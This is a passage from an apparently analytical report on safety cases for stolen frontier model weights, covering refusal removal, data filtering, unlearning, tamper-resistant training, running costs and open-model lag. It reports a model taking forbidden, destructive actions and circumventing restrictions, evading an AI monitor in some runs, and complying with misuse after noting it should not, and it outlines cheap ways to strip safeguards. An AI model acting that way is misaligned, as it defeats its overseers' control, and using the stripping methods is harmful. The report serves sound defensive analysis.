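| Finding a new flaw in open-source software and gaining some control over memory | 32% of targets | 18% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 84% | 78% |

The difference between the columns is large for turning flaws into attacks and small for reproducing known flaws. A thief would gain that whole difference at once. Anthropic ran these tests on the ordinary Mythos 5, with its refusal training still in place, so a thief who described an attack as a security exercise might not have to alter the weights.

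The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on two simulated company networks, neither of which had staff responding to the attack. Starting from inside the weakly defended network, the model completed the attack in six out of ten attempts. It did not complete the attack on the other network, which had basic defences such as antivirus software. The institute concluded that the model could attack small companies with weak security once it had access to their networks.

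Anthropic gave six two-person teams 16 hours to design a defence against a crop disease with the help of Mythos 5. Three teams included a specialist in plant disease, and three had a biologist from another field. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team. Graders estimated that the plans would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. Refusals did not interfere because the task was harmless, but Fable 5's classifiers restrict advanced biological research of this kind.

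For the openly dangerous biology tests, Anthropic mostly used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, with its training against harmful requests removed. Five teams used it to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. The model also made basic errors and was weak at producing new ideas. Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic still judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

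The system card says that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at these biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such states were making this a priority, so its judgement that the overall risk was low depended partly on what those states wanted, as well as on its security.

The helpful-only version is also evidence that refusal training can be removed from a frontier model. Anthropic removed it with its own tools and data, which a thief would lack, but OpenAI's work on gpt-oss and the work on Kimi K2 suggest that a capable group could do the same without a developer's private data. A thief could also avoid having to remove refusal training by stealing the helpful-only version.

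### Whether good character lasts longer

Some developers try to train good values as well as refusals. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to follow a constitution, a document that describes the character the model should have. In principle, values that affect everything a model does could be harder to remove than a habit of declining certain requests.

Anthropic's audit of the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 offers some evidence. Another AI model ran about 1,450 investigations that placed this version in situations where it might misbehave. Like the original, the helpful-only version very rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. But when asked to help with misuse, it often said that an AI should not help, and then helped anyway.

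A separate review of transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests found the same pattern. In six of the biology transcripts that researchers checked by hand, the helpful-only version considered refusing but complied. In two others, it wrote that it would not try too hard to get past DNA-order screening. Anthropic could not tell whether this made the answers any less useful, but what remained of the model's character did little to hinder a malicious user.

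Another experiment on the ordinary Mythos 5 suggests why. Anthropic slightly suppressed an internal pattern linked to the model's awareness that it might be in a test. The model cooperated more with misuse and more readily accepted claims of permission that it could not check. It often still noted the problem in its reasoning but ignored it in its final answer. It still rarely helped with weapons of mass destruction, so the change did not weaken every restraint. But someone with the weights can make changes like this, and stronger ones.

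Good character therefore seems to outlast refusals in one respect. If a thief removed only the refusals, a safety case could claim with some justification that the model would still be unlikely to start something harmful by itself, even though it would help a person who asked. The evidence is thin, though, because Anthropic made a single helpful-only version, did not try to damage the rest of the model's character, and describes the audit as lightweight. A thief could deliberately train the character away, or spoil it by accident, since Dombrowski and colleagues note that further training can cause other kinds of misaligned behaviour.

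### What a thief inherits from a misaligned model

A stolen copy also keeps any bad tendencies that the developer failed to train out. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity indicates that it represents these actions as forbidden while carrying them out. During trial use inside the company, it sometimes got around restrictions to finish its work. Anthropic considered the resulting risk very low, partly because of its own monitoring and security, which would not apply to a stolen copy.

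Monitoring can make a large difference. In one test, evaluators told Mythos 5 to complete a harmful side task without raising the suspicion of an AI monitor. The monitor caught nearly every attempt when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning. When it saw only the visible output, Mythos 5 succeeded undetected in about 14% of runs. A thief who wants results quickly may run the model without any monitor.

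The model could also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted by tampering with the training data. Anthropic has seen no successful example of this but says it is hard to rule out completely. The thief, who would not have the training data or the records of earlier tests, would find a backdoor harder to detect than the developer would.

This creates a risk even if the thief doesn't want to cause a catastrophe. A state might steal a model to speed up its own research, then give the model access to important systems and lose control of it.

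### What refusal training is still worth

Before a theft, refusal training prevents many harmful responses. Without any classifiers, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.1% of harmful requests across 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. Fable 5, with its classifiers on, scored about the same, at 96.9%. The classifiers cover a few especially dangerous fields, while refusal training covers nearly everything else, such as requests for help with fraud or violence.

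Refusals are also a second layer of protection when a classifier fails. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards for single questions in a few hours, but they could not reliably get it to complete long attacks.

Refusals are far from perfect even against people who don't have the weights. In Hadley's tests, changing the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Customers can also weaken refusals if a company lets them train its model on their own examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which researchers removed a closed model's protections this way. But the developer can inspect those examples, block the customer or withdraw the service.

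Refusals might also slow some people down after a leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. That protection lasts only until somebody shares an altered copy. If one person spends a week removing the refusals and a thousand people use the result, that is about ten minutes of work per user. People already share such versions of open models on the same sites as the originals.

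Refusal training would do little to stop a state from using a stolen model for AI research, even before the state tried to remove that training, because most of the work is ordinary programming and experiments that there is no reason to train a model to refuse. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop Fable 5 from helping rivals build frontier models, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

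In the earlier risk formula, refusal training can therefore lower g, the risk while the developer's safeguards are in place, but it should hardly affect u, the risk after a theft. A developer can estimate u by testing a version of the model without refusals, as Anthropic did for biology, and should assume that a thief could make such a version after a short delay at most.

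## Whether limits on capability survive when an attacker has the weights

A thief who removes a model's refusals can use whatever abilities the model has. Developers limit capabilities so that, even without refusals, the model can give little help with certain harms. They can keep dangerous material out of the training data, remove the knowledge afterwards, train the model to resist relearning it, or decline to train such a capable model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) warns that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. A safety case therefore needs to estimate how much computing, data and expertise a thief would need to restore the ability.

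### Keeping the knowledge out

A model cannot recall facts it has never read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested how much protection this gives. The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents that looked relevant to biological threats.

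The filter used a list of keywords that another AI model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on dangerous biology. In the strict version, the team discarded every document containing at least two of the keywords, which removed about 8% of the main training data. In a more lenient version, the team ran a small classifier on the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored those it labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

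The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, where the models never saw the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

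O'Brien and colleagues then acted as attackers, training the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing topics over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly eroded the safeguards added after training.

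Filtering was much less effective when the prompt contained the missing facts. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions written by the team when each came with a passage containing the answer. A second technique, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made them worse at using such passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

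O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little if the user could have found the same passage with a search engine. That is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a model that can read a hundred papers, identify where they disagree and turn them into a plan. When OpenAI attacked its own gpt-oss, giving the model a web browser was one of the two changes that helped most in biology.

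### The price of putting it back

Anthropic is less confident about its own filtering. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it says it removed some training data to make its models less dangerous in biology, and that this "somewhat hampered" them, but that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning. A safety case that assumes theft therefore can't rely much on this filtering against such an attacker.

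The removal also left a lot of ability in place. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, scored 0.60 on a test of creative engineering with harmless organisms, compared with 0.14 for biologists with doctorates. Anthropic treats this test as a weak signal about novel weapons. Still, a model that scores this well is far from the ignorance that O'Brien and colleagues produced in their much smaller models.

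The computing needed to reverse data filtering can be very cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. These models help researchers design medicines but might also help someone design a pathogen. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. For the largest model, the fine-tuning took at most $79 of computing.

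Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one full attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the same attack on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $7,000. This is only a rough guide, because a frontier model might need more or less training data. But even a hundred times as much, $700,000, would fit within the budget of a few million dollars that OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

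Attackers may find good data harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that collecting truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. This could stop a small group with no biologists, but it would hardly hinder a state weapons programme, which employs specialists. For protein models, most of the data are already public.

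A thief might steal the filtered-out data along with the model. To filter its training set, a developer has to find the most dangerous documents, and if it keeps them, it has collected much of what an attacker needs to reverse the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they had removed. A company that relies on filtering should delete those documents or guard them as carefully as the weights.

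This is a problem for the standard that Shah and colleagues proposed, under which restoring an ability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. A perfectly filtered model meets that standard automatically, because it never had the ability. Yet if the model is already competent in chemistry, statistics and scientific English, it may need only a little further training in the missing subject. A safety case should therefore state how much money, time and specialist staff it would take to restore the ability, as well as showing that the model lacked the ability at the start.

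### Removing knowledge after training

Developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, and retraining from scratch on filtered data is expensive. Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from the finished model instead. A widely used one, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text on a dangerous topic produces nearly random internal activity, while activity on other topics stays the same.

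Knowledge removed by unlearning tends to come back quickly with fine-tuning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares RMU, an unlearning method, with two ways of filtering training data. It uses medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because its models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. One filter dropped whole documents, while the other blanked out only the medical words and phrases, so the model could still learn from the rest of the page. At the largest size, undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as much fine-tuning as undoing the word-by-word filter, even though RMU had made the model appear to know less medicine before fine-tuning.

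Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried unlearning during training. They filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much medical text an attacker then needed to bring a model with about a billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Method | Tokens needed to undo it | Approximate number of words |
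|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 75,000 |
| Filtering whole documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 110,000 |
| Filtering word by word | 0.23 million | 170,000 |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 1.6 million |

Suppression during training made the attack 20 times longer than filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. RMU added very little. But even the best result in the table, 1.6 million words, is only about as much text as 16 to 20 ordinary books, which would be a minor obstacle for someone who could steal a frontier model. The target was also fairly low, since an unfiltered model of this size doesn't have expert medical knowledge.

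The token counts in different studies are not comparable because the studies used different texts, model sizes and tests of success. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted hundreds of millions of tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after a hundred thousand. A developer can use these studies to rank methods, but not to predict how many tokens its own model would resist.

A thief who trains a stolen model further might restore unlearned knowledge without meaning to. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the unlearning method RMU to lower an open-weight Qwen model's score on WMDP-Bio from 83.2% to 44.1%. Ordinary further training, of the kind developers use to improve a model, brought the score back up to 78.3%.

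### Parts that can be cut out

Some researchers try to concentrate dangerous knowledge in one part of a model and then delete that part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small share of a model's parameters for biology. Training on text labelled as biology changed only those parameters, and the model processed text labelled as something else without using them. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

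They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the model's knowledge of biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. Filtering did about as well, requiring 85 million to 92 million. The main advantage of reserving parameters is that labelling mistakes do less harm. If some biology text is left unlabelled, the model still tends to store what it learns from it in the reserved part, whereas a filtered model learns it like any other text. The drawback is that training on everything else took about 6% more computing.

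Jin and colleagues found a way to do something similar with a finished model. Many large models are divided into "experts", groups of parameters that handle different pieces of text. The researchers added new experts, steered dangerous knowledge into them and deleted them. On the Qwen model, this cut the WMDP-Bio score by 48 percentage points and changed the general knowledge score by less than three. After a small amount of RMU to remove what remained, the WMDP-Bio score was 32.4%. The same ordinary training that had nearly reversed RMU alone raised it only to 42.8%. That is a large improvement, but a thief would train the model on dangerous biology, which is a much harder test.

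Both methods appeal to developers because they can provide two models for little more than the price of one. Jin and colleagues propose giving the complete version to authorised researchers and the reduced version to the public. This makes sense for an open-weight release, since outsiders never receive the deleted part. It doesn't protect against theft if the company keeps the complete version on its own servers, because the thief will take that one. The same is true of a filtered model if the company also runs an unfiltered version for trusted customers. A safety case can count a capability limit only if the limit applies to every copy a thief could reach, including backups and versions saved partway through training.

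### Training a model to resist tampering

The best-known method of tamper-resistant training is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for harm, then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still be safe after that attack. If this worked against every kind of fine-tuning, a developer could keep the model's useful abilities and still deny a thief the dangerous ones.

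*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports the original tests of TAR, against 26 simulated attackers in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity. The attacks varied in data, settings and fine-tuning method, and most ran for 500 steps. TAR withstood many attacks that defeated earlier safeguards. But it did less well against some that changed only a small set of parameters or used learning rates unlike those it was trained against, and a real thief could choose either approach.

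Later tests were much less favourable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that such defences are very hard to test properly, and that tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the defences examined in that paper were TAR and a similar method, RepNoise. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR as a comparison because they considered it expensive and delicate. They also cited findings by Qi's team and others that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

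Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked the defences TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning. SEAM is meant to make a model's general abilities collapse if anyone trains it for harm. One attack edited the weights to weaken refusals, and the other supplied the beginning of the model's answer. The table shows the results of the first attack on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, as the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer.

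| Defence | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

TAR helped, especially on BeaverTails, but it was far from a guarantee. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, which somewhat overstates the attack's success, although ten well-chosen versions achieved most of the same effect. They had trained both defences to preserve refusals, so the results do not directly measure whether TAR can keep a model from relearning biology. The results do illustrate why the approach is fragile, because the knowledge is still in the model and a defence against one way of reaching it may not cover another.

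Kuo and colleagues built a further defence that trains against their own weight-editing attack, and it cut success rates by 10% to 20%. The next attacker may use a different attack. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models with nine attacks. It describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, because researchers choose different attacks, assumptions and measures. A shared set of tests should expose weak defences sooner. A safety case should give a defence no credit against a thief who has the weights and plenty of time until it has survived several years of determined attack by outsiders.

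### Not training the model at all

The most reliable way to limit a capability is never to build a model that has it. An attacker who steals a weaker model must then supply whatever it lacks.

Keeping a finished model private is quite different, because a thief can still copy the weights from wherever the company stores them. The model may even be a more attractive target if it is the company's best. Keeping it private does help a little, since fewer servers need to hold the weights and fewer people need access to them. In the earlier example, where p is 5%, g is 0.1% and u is 2%, cancelling the release removes g but leaves a 0.1% risk from theft, which is just over half the original total.

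A developer could train in stages and stop when tests show that a dangerous ability is close. The tests would have to be frequent, because a thief could take an overly capable version before anyone had finished evaluating it. If the developer overshoots, it can delete the weights. Unlike a decision not to release them, deletion prevents later theft, but it works only if nobody has already copied the weights.

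Anthropic's ASL-2 models, which it considers too weak to help a weapon-maker much, roughly fit this approach. In February these included Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic describes as a major commercial model, so a company that stopped at this level could still sell its models. But Anthropic has also trained much stronger models, and a thief who got into its systems would have little reason to take Haiku instead of one of those.

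A group that steals a weak model and has enough computing power could make it more capable by continuing its training, connecting it to better tools or combining it with other models. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did not cover what a state with its own AI programme could do. Stealing a modest model would save such a state some of the cost of building a better one, and the developer's decision to limit the model's capability would delay the state only for as long as the remaining work takes.

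### What the limits cost in useful work

Experiments support the idea that capability limits suit biology because most users don't need the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found no general loss of capability, and the largest protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained without virus data performed about as well on other proteins as those trained with it.

Researchers whose work is close to the filtered topics would notice the gap in the model's knowledge, though. Someone developing a vaccine needs a model that understands viruses, and filters also remove a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only about 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering word by word removed less harmless text, but removing medical text still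 made their models slightly worse at biology.

Anthropic worries about the same trade-off with its classifiers. It has not extended them to every use that might contribute to a novel weapon, because this could slow beneficial research in the life sciences, and it is unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. A developer can switch off a classifier for a trusted laboratory, but a limit in the weights affects everyone who uses that model, unless the company keeps a second, complete version, which a thief could steal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that trusted users of a filtered model could be given access to a separate database of the missing facts. That would keep the knowledge out of stolen weights, but it would give a thief a good reason to steal the database too.

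Harmful skills are much harder to separate from useful ones in software. To write a working attack, a model has to read unfamiliar code, understand how a computer manages memory, work out what will go wrong and debug its attempts. Programmers want models to have all of these skills. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the abilities so intertwined that nobody yet knows whether filtering can limit one without the other.

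Jin and colleagues lowered their models' scores on WMDP-Cyber, the computer security counterpart of WMDP-Bio, with little effect on general ability. But the test consists of multiple-choice questions about security. A model could lose its knowledge of the names of attack techniques and still find a flaw by reading the code. Nobody has shown that a frontier model can lose its skill at attacking software and still program at a first-rate level, so for now a safety case should assume that it can't.

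Automated AI research poses the same difficulty, because removing the skills it requires would leave a developer with little worth selling. Filtering also appears to do little against harms that need no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that it has not produced durable safeguards against simple tendencies, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. For all these dangers, the only limit likely to survive theft is one on the model's overall capability.

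### Whether a stronger model can work out what is missing

Research suggests that language models can sometimes infer a fact from hints scattered across their training data, even when no single document states it. Casper and colleagues therefore ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from material that a filter had correctly passed as harmless. For example, a model trained on a great deal of cell biology, chemistry and laboratory practice might reconstruct part of a method missing from that data.

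In a small example, Maiwald and colleagues took a protein model that had never seen viral proteins and fine-tuned it only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its predictions about viral mutations improved, closing 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model, so some of what it had lacked was evidently general skill. But an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning was still clearly better, which suggests that the missing viral data also mattered.

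Evidence on how model size changes the effects of filtering is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering leaves larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts. In medicine, their 1.8-billion-parameter model with the word-by-word filter was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to the computing used in their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found instead that larger protein models needed more. Glarou and Jaggi's results for ordinary document filtering hardly changed with model size.

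None of these models is near the frontier. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, while some open-weight models now have more than a trillion, and none had the long training in step-by-step reasoning that recent models receive. A reasoning model can propose an answer, detect a conflict with other facts it learned in training, and try again. If it can also search the scientific literature, it may not need to have memorised the missing facts. These results are therefore best treated as an upper limit on the protection a developer can claim for a frontier model until someone tests one directly.

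Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's study of gpt-oss as a case where filtering proved ineffective, and they suspect that success depends heavily on how a developer implements it. Filtering also seems to work better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic within it, perhaps because a model can infer a small amount of missing information from related knowledge. An effective filter would therefore have to remove more of the field's useful knowledge too.

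### Which limits a safety case could rely on

Whether limits on capability survive depends on who has the weights and what they want to do. The table gives a judgement for each combination of attacker and goal, assuming the attacker could not have stolen a more capable copy instead.

| Who has the weights | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks and AI research |
|---|---|---|
| A person or small group without AI specialists | Thorough filtering could carry real weight, until somebody shares a retrained version | Only a less capable model |
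| A criminal group or company with AI specialists but no biologists | Filtering adds delay, mostly because good data is hard to assemble | Only a less capable model |
| A state with AI specialists and biologists | Filtering adds little | A less capable model helps until the state improves it |

Unlearning after training and tamper-resistant training are left out because neither has held up well enough to support a claim about theft. They may still be worth using. In *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, circuit breaking made filtered models more robust to some attacks. But a safety case's conclusion should not depend on them.

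Filtering is more useful against a leak than the low price of computing suggests. If an employee posts a model online, almost anyone can remove its refusals or download a version without them. Restoring knowledge of dangerous biology takes someone who can find the right documents, can judge whether the retrained model is correct, and is willing to help strangers build weapons. Few people meet all three conditions. But once one of them shares the retrained model, everybody else can skip the work, so the developer should count filtering as a delay and estimate when it will end.

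In the earlier breakdown by type of thief, theft contributed 0.10% to the total risk from homemade biological weapons. If filtering halved the harm from criminals who sell copies and from an employee's leak, but did not change the harm from a state, that contribution would fall to 0.06%.

To justify such a claim, the developer would have to attack its own model, which it is well placed to do because it knows exactly which documents it removed. It should fine-tune the model on those documents, give it a browser and the relevant papers, and record how much money, time and expertise it takes to restore the dangerous ability. OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss on the documents it had removed, so its tests may have understated what a well-informed thief could achieve. If a few specialists can restore the ability in a week, the safety case should treat a capable thief as having the unfiltered model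 from the start.

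## What a thief gains that was not already available

Stealing all of a model's abilities adds to the danger only if someone then does harm they could not have done otherwise. That person may not be the thief, and may have had other ways to get a similar model.

### Who steals and who misuses

States are best able to steal a frontier model, but many safety cases are about individuals and small groups, who gain nothing if a state keeps the weights to itself. A safety case about homemade weapons can therefore reasonably place little emphasis on theft by a state.

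The weights may not stay with the state, though, and for some harms the state is itself the likely misuser.

| What happens after the theft | Harms it matters most for |
|---|---|
| The thief sells copies or access | Hacking and fraud for profit; weapons, if a buyer wants them |
| Somebody steals the weights from the thief | Depends on the second thief; any of these harms if they publish the model |
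| The thief publishes the weights | Homemade weapons and crime, since anyone can download the model |
| The state uses the model itself | Espionage, sabotage and AI research |

If a thief sells copies of the weights, any buyer can duplicate the file and resell it for less. The thief can avoid this by renting out access to the model on a hidden server, and customers then don't need their own chips or engineers. But the thief has to keep a service running that investigators might find.

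A state has less reason to publish a stolen model, since publishing would end its private advantage and help criminals at home. It might still publish the model to damage a foreign company's sales. It could also give the weights to a domestic company, which might alter them and release the result as its own open-weight model.

Even a modest chance that the weights spread from a state greatly increases the risk. In the earlier made-up figures for homemade weapons, the risk was 12.5% after an employee posted the weights online and 0.5% after a state stole them. Both figures can hold only if the state's copy has at most a 4% chance of reaching the public. If that chance were 20%, the risk after theft by a state would be at least 2.5%. Given the 4% chance that a state steals the weights, state theft would then contribute at least 0.1% to the total risk, as much as all three kinds of thief contributed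 together before. A. Q. Khan's resale of centrifuge designs suggests that 20% is not absurd.

A state that steals the weights can use them for cyberattacks and AI research without passing them on, so a safety case that covers these harms must account for theft by states.

### The chips and people a thief needs

To run a model, a thief mainly needs enough fast memory to hold the weights. The two-terabyte model in the earlier examples has a trillion parameters, stored in 16 bits each. With an extra fifth for the text the model is working on, it needs 2.4 terabytes of memory. That takes 30 processors with 80 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's H100, which in practice means four servers of eight. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the model needs 0.6 terabytes and fits on one server.

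The table is based on an assumed rent of $3 an hour per processor. For large-scale use, the assumptions are 10,000 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second continuously, and servers that each produce 2,500 tokens a second by handling many requests at once.

| Use | Processors | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|
| One compressed copy | 8 | $210,000 |
| One full copy | 32 | $840,000 |
| 10,000 agents, compressed model | 1,600 | $42 million |

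The real cost could easily be several times higher or lower than these rough figures. Larger models also need more servers. A compressed copy of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would need three instead of one.

Hardware costs would hardly stop a small-scale misuser. The novices in the example safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and their co-authors had less than $30,000, which would rent one server for about 52 days. Someone who wants a few dozen answers needs it for a few hours. Getting the weights and running them with suitable software is harder, but after a public leak other people would soon explain how to do both.

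A criminal group could afford a few servers and one or two engineers, which is enough to plan attacks or sell access. Running thousands of agents takes more money, a team to keep hundreds of servers working, and people who can give the agents useful tasks and check the results. Chinese companies already do this with very large models of their own, and so do cloud companies in other countries. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is about 900 times what the 10,000 agents would write, although the figure probably also includes text that models read.

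A state without an AI industry could still use a few copies of a stolen model for hacking. It would gain much less from using them for AI research, because they would need many more chips to run their experiments.

### How fast a stolen copy ages

A stolen model does not get the developer's later improvements. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On that index, Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released on 4 November. Somebody who stole Fable 5 on its first day would have had just under five months before a better general-purpose model became freely available.

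The copy would still have had some value after that. The same weights contain the hacking ability of Mythos 5, which a general index may not measure well. A thief can also keep training the model, give it better tools, or use it to help build a successor by writing code, running experiments and producing training examples.

How much a stolen model speeds up the thief's research depends on what else the thief could use. Suppose a stolen model would let a state's researchers work 20% faster, and the best model they already have would let them work 15% faster. Over a year they would do 14.4 months' work instead of 13.8, a gain of about two and a half weeks. If their own model gave them no help, the gain would be 2.4 months. A state with a weak AI industry might benefit more in percentage terms, but it would have fewer researchers to speed up and fewer chips for them to use.

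### How far behind the free models are

A thief's most obvious alternative is to wait for an open-weight model that is as good. Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Besides Raschka's figures, there are estimates for general ability from the research group Epoch AI and from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the lag in hacking ability.

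| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months; 6 for the best US open model |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average; 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

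Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Epoch AI gets its four-month figure by treating an open model as caught up once the closed model is no longer clearly better. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December.

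There is no clear trend. Epoch AI's average rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four months in early 2026, while UK AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

The lag also varies a lot by skill. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. It was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choice on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

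Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Open models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the same Chrome test, ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind GLM-5.3, which was released later, in August.

Open models are cheap for someone who can wait for them. UK AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. People without access to a server have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

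These measurements probably understate what a thief would gain. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers have tuned them to the public ones. Epoch AI and Raschka also leave out unreleased models. A thief inside a developer's network can take those too, and may get a model months ahead of anything on sale.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

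A company can also acquire some of a model's abilities without taking the weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Developers often distill their own models, but the terms of use of US AI companies restrict customers from using distillation to build rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic said early in 2026 that Chinese companies had distilled their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That September, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a more detailed accusation, naming six companies, in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

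| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, and a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming and customer service |
| MiniMax | Used Claude and Gemini to improve M2, and tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product |
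| StepFun | Used Claude and several versions of GPT-5 to improve Step 4 |
| Z.ai | Took billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data, as well as data from Claude Opus |

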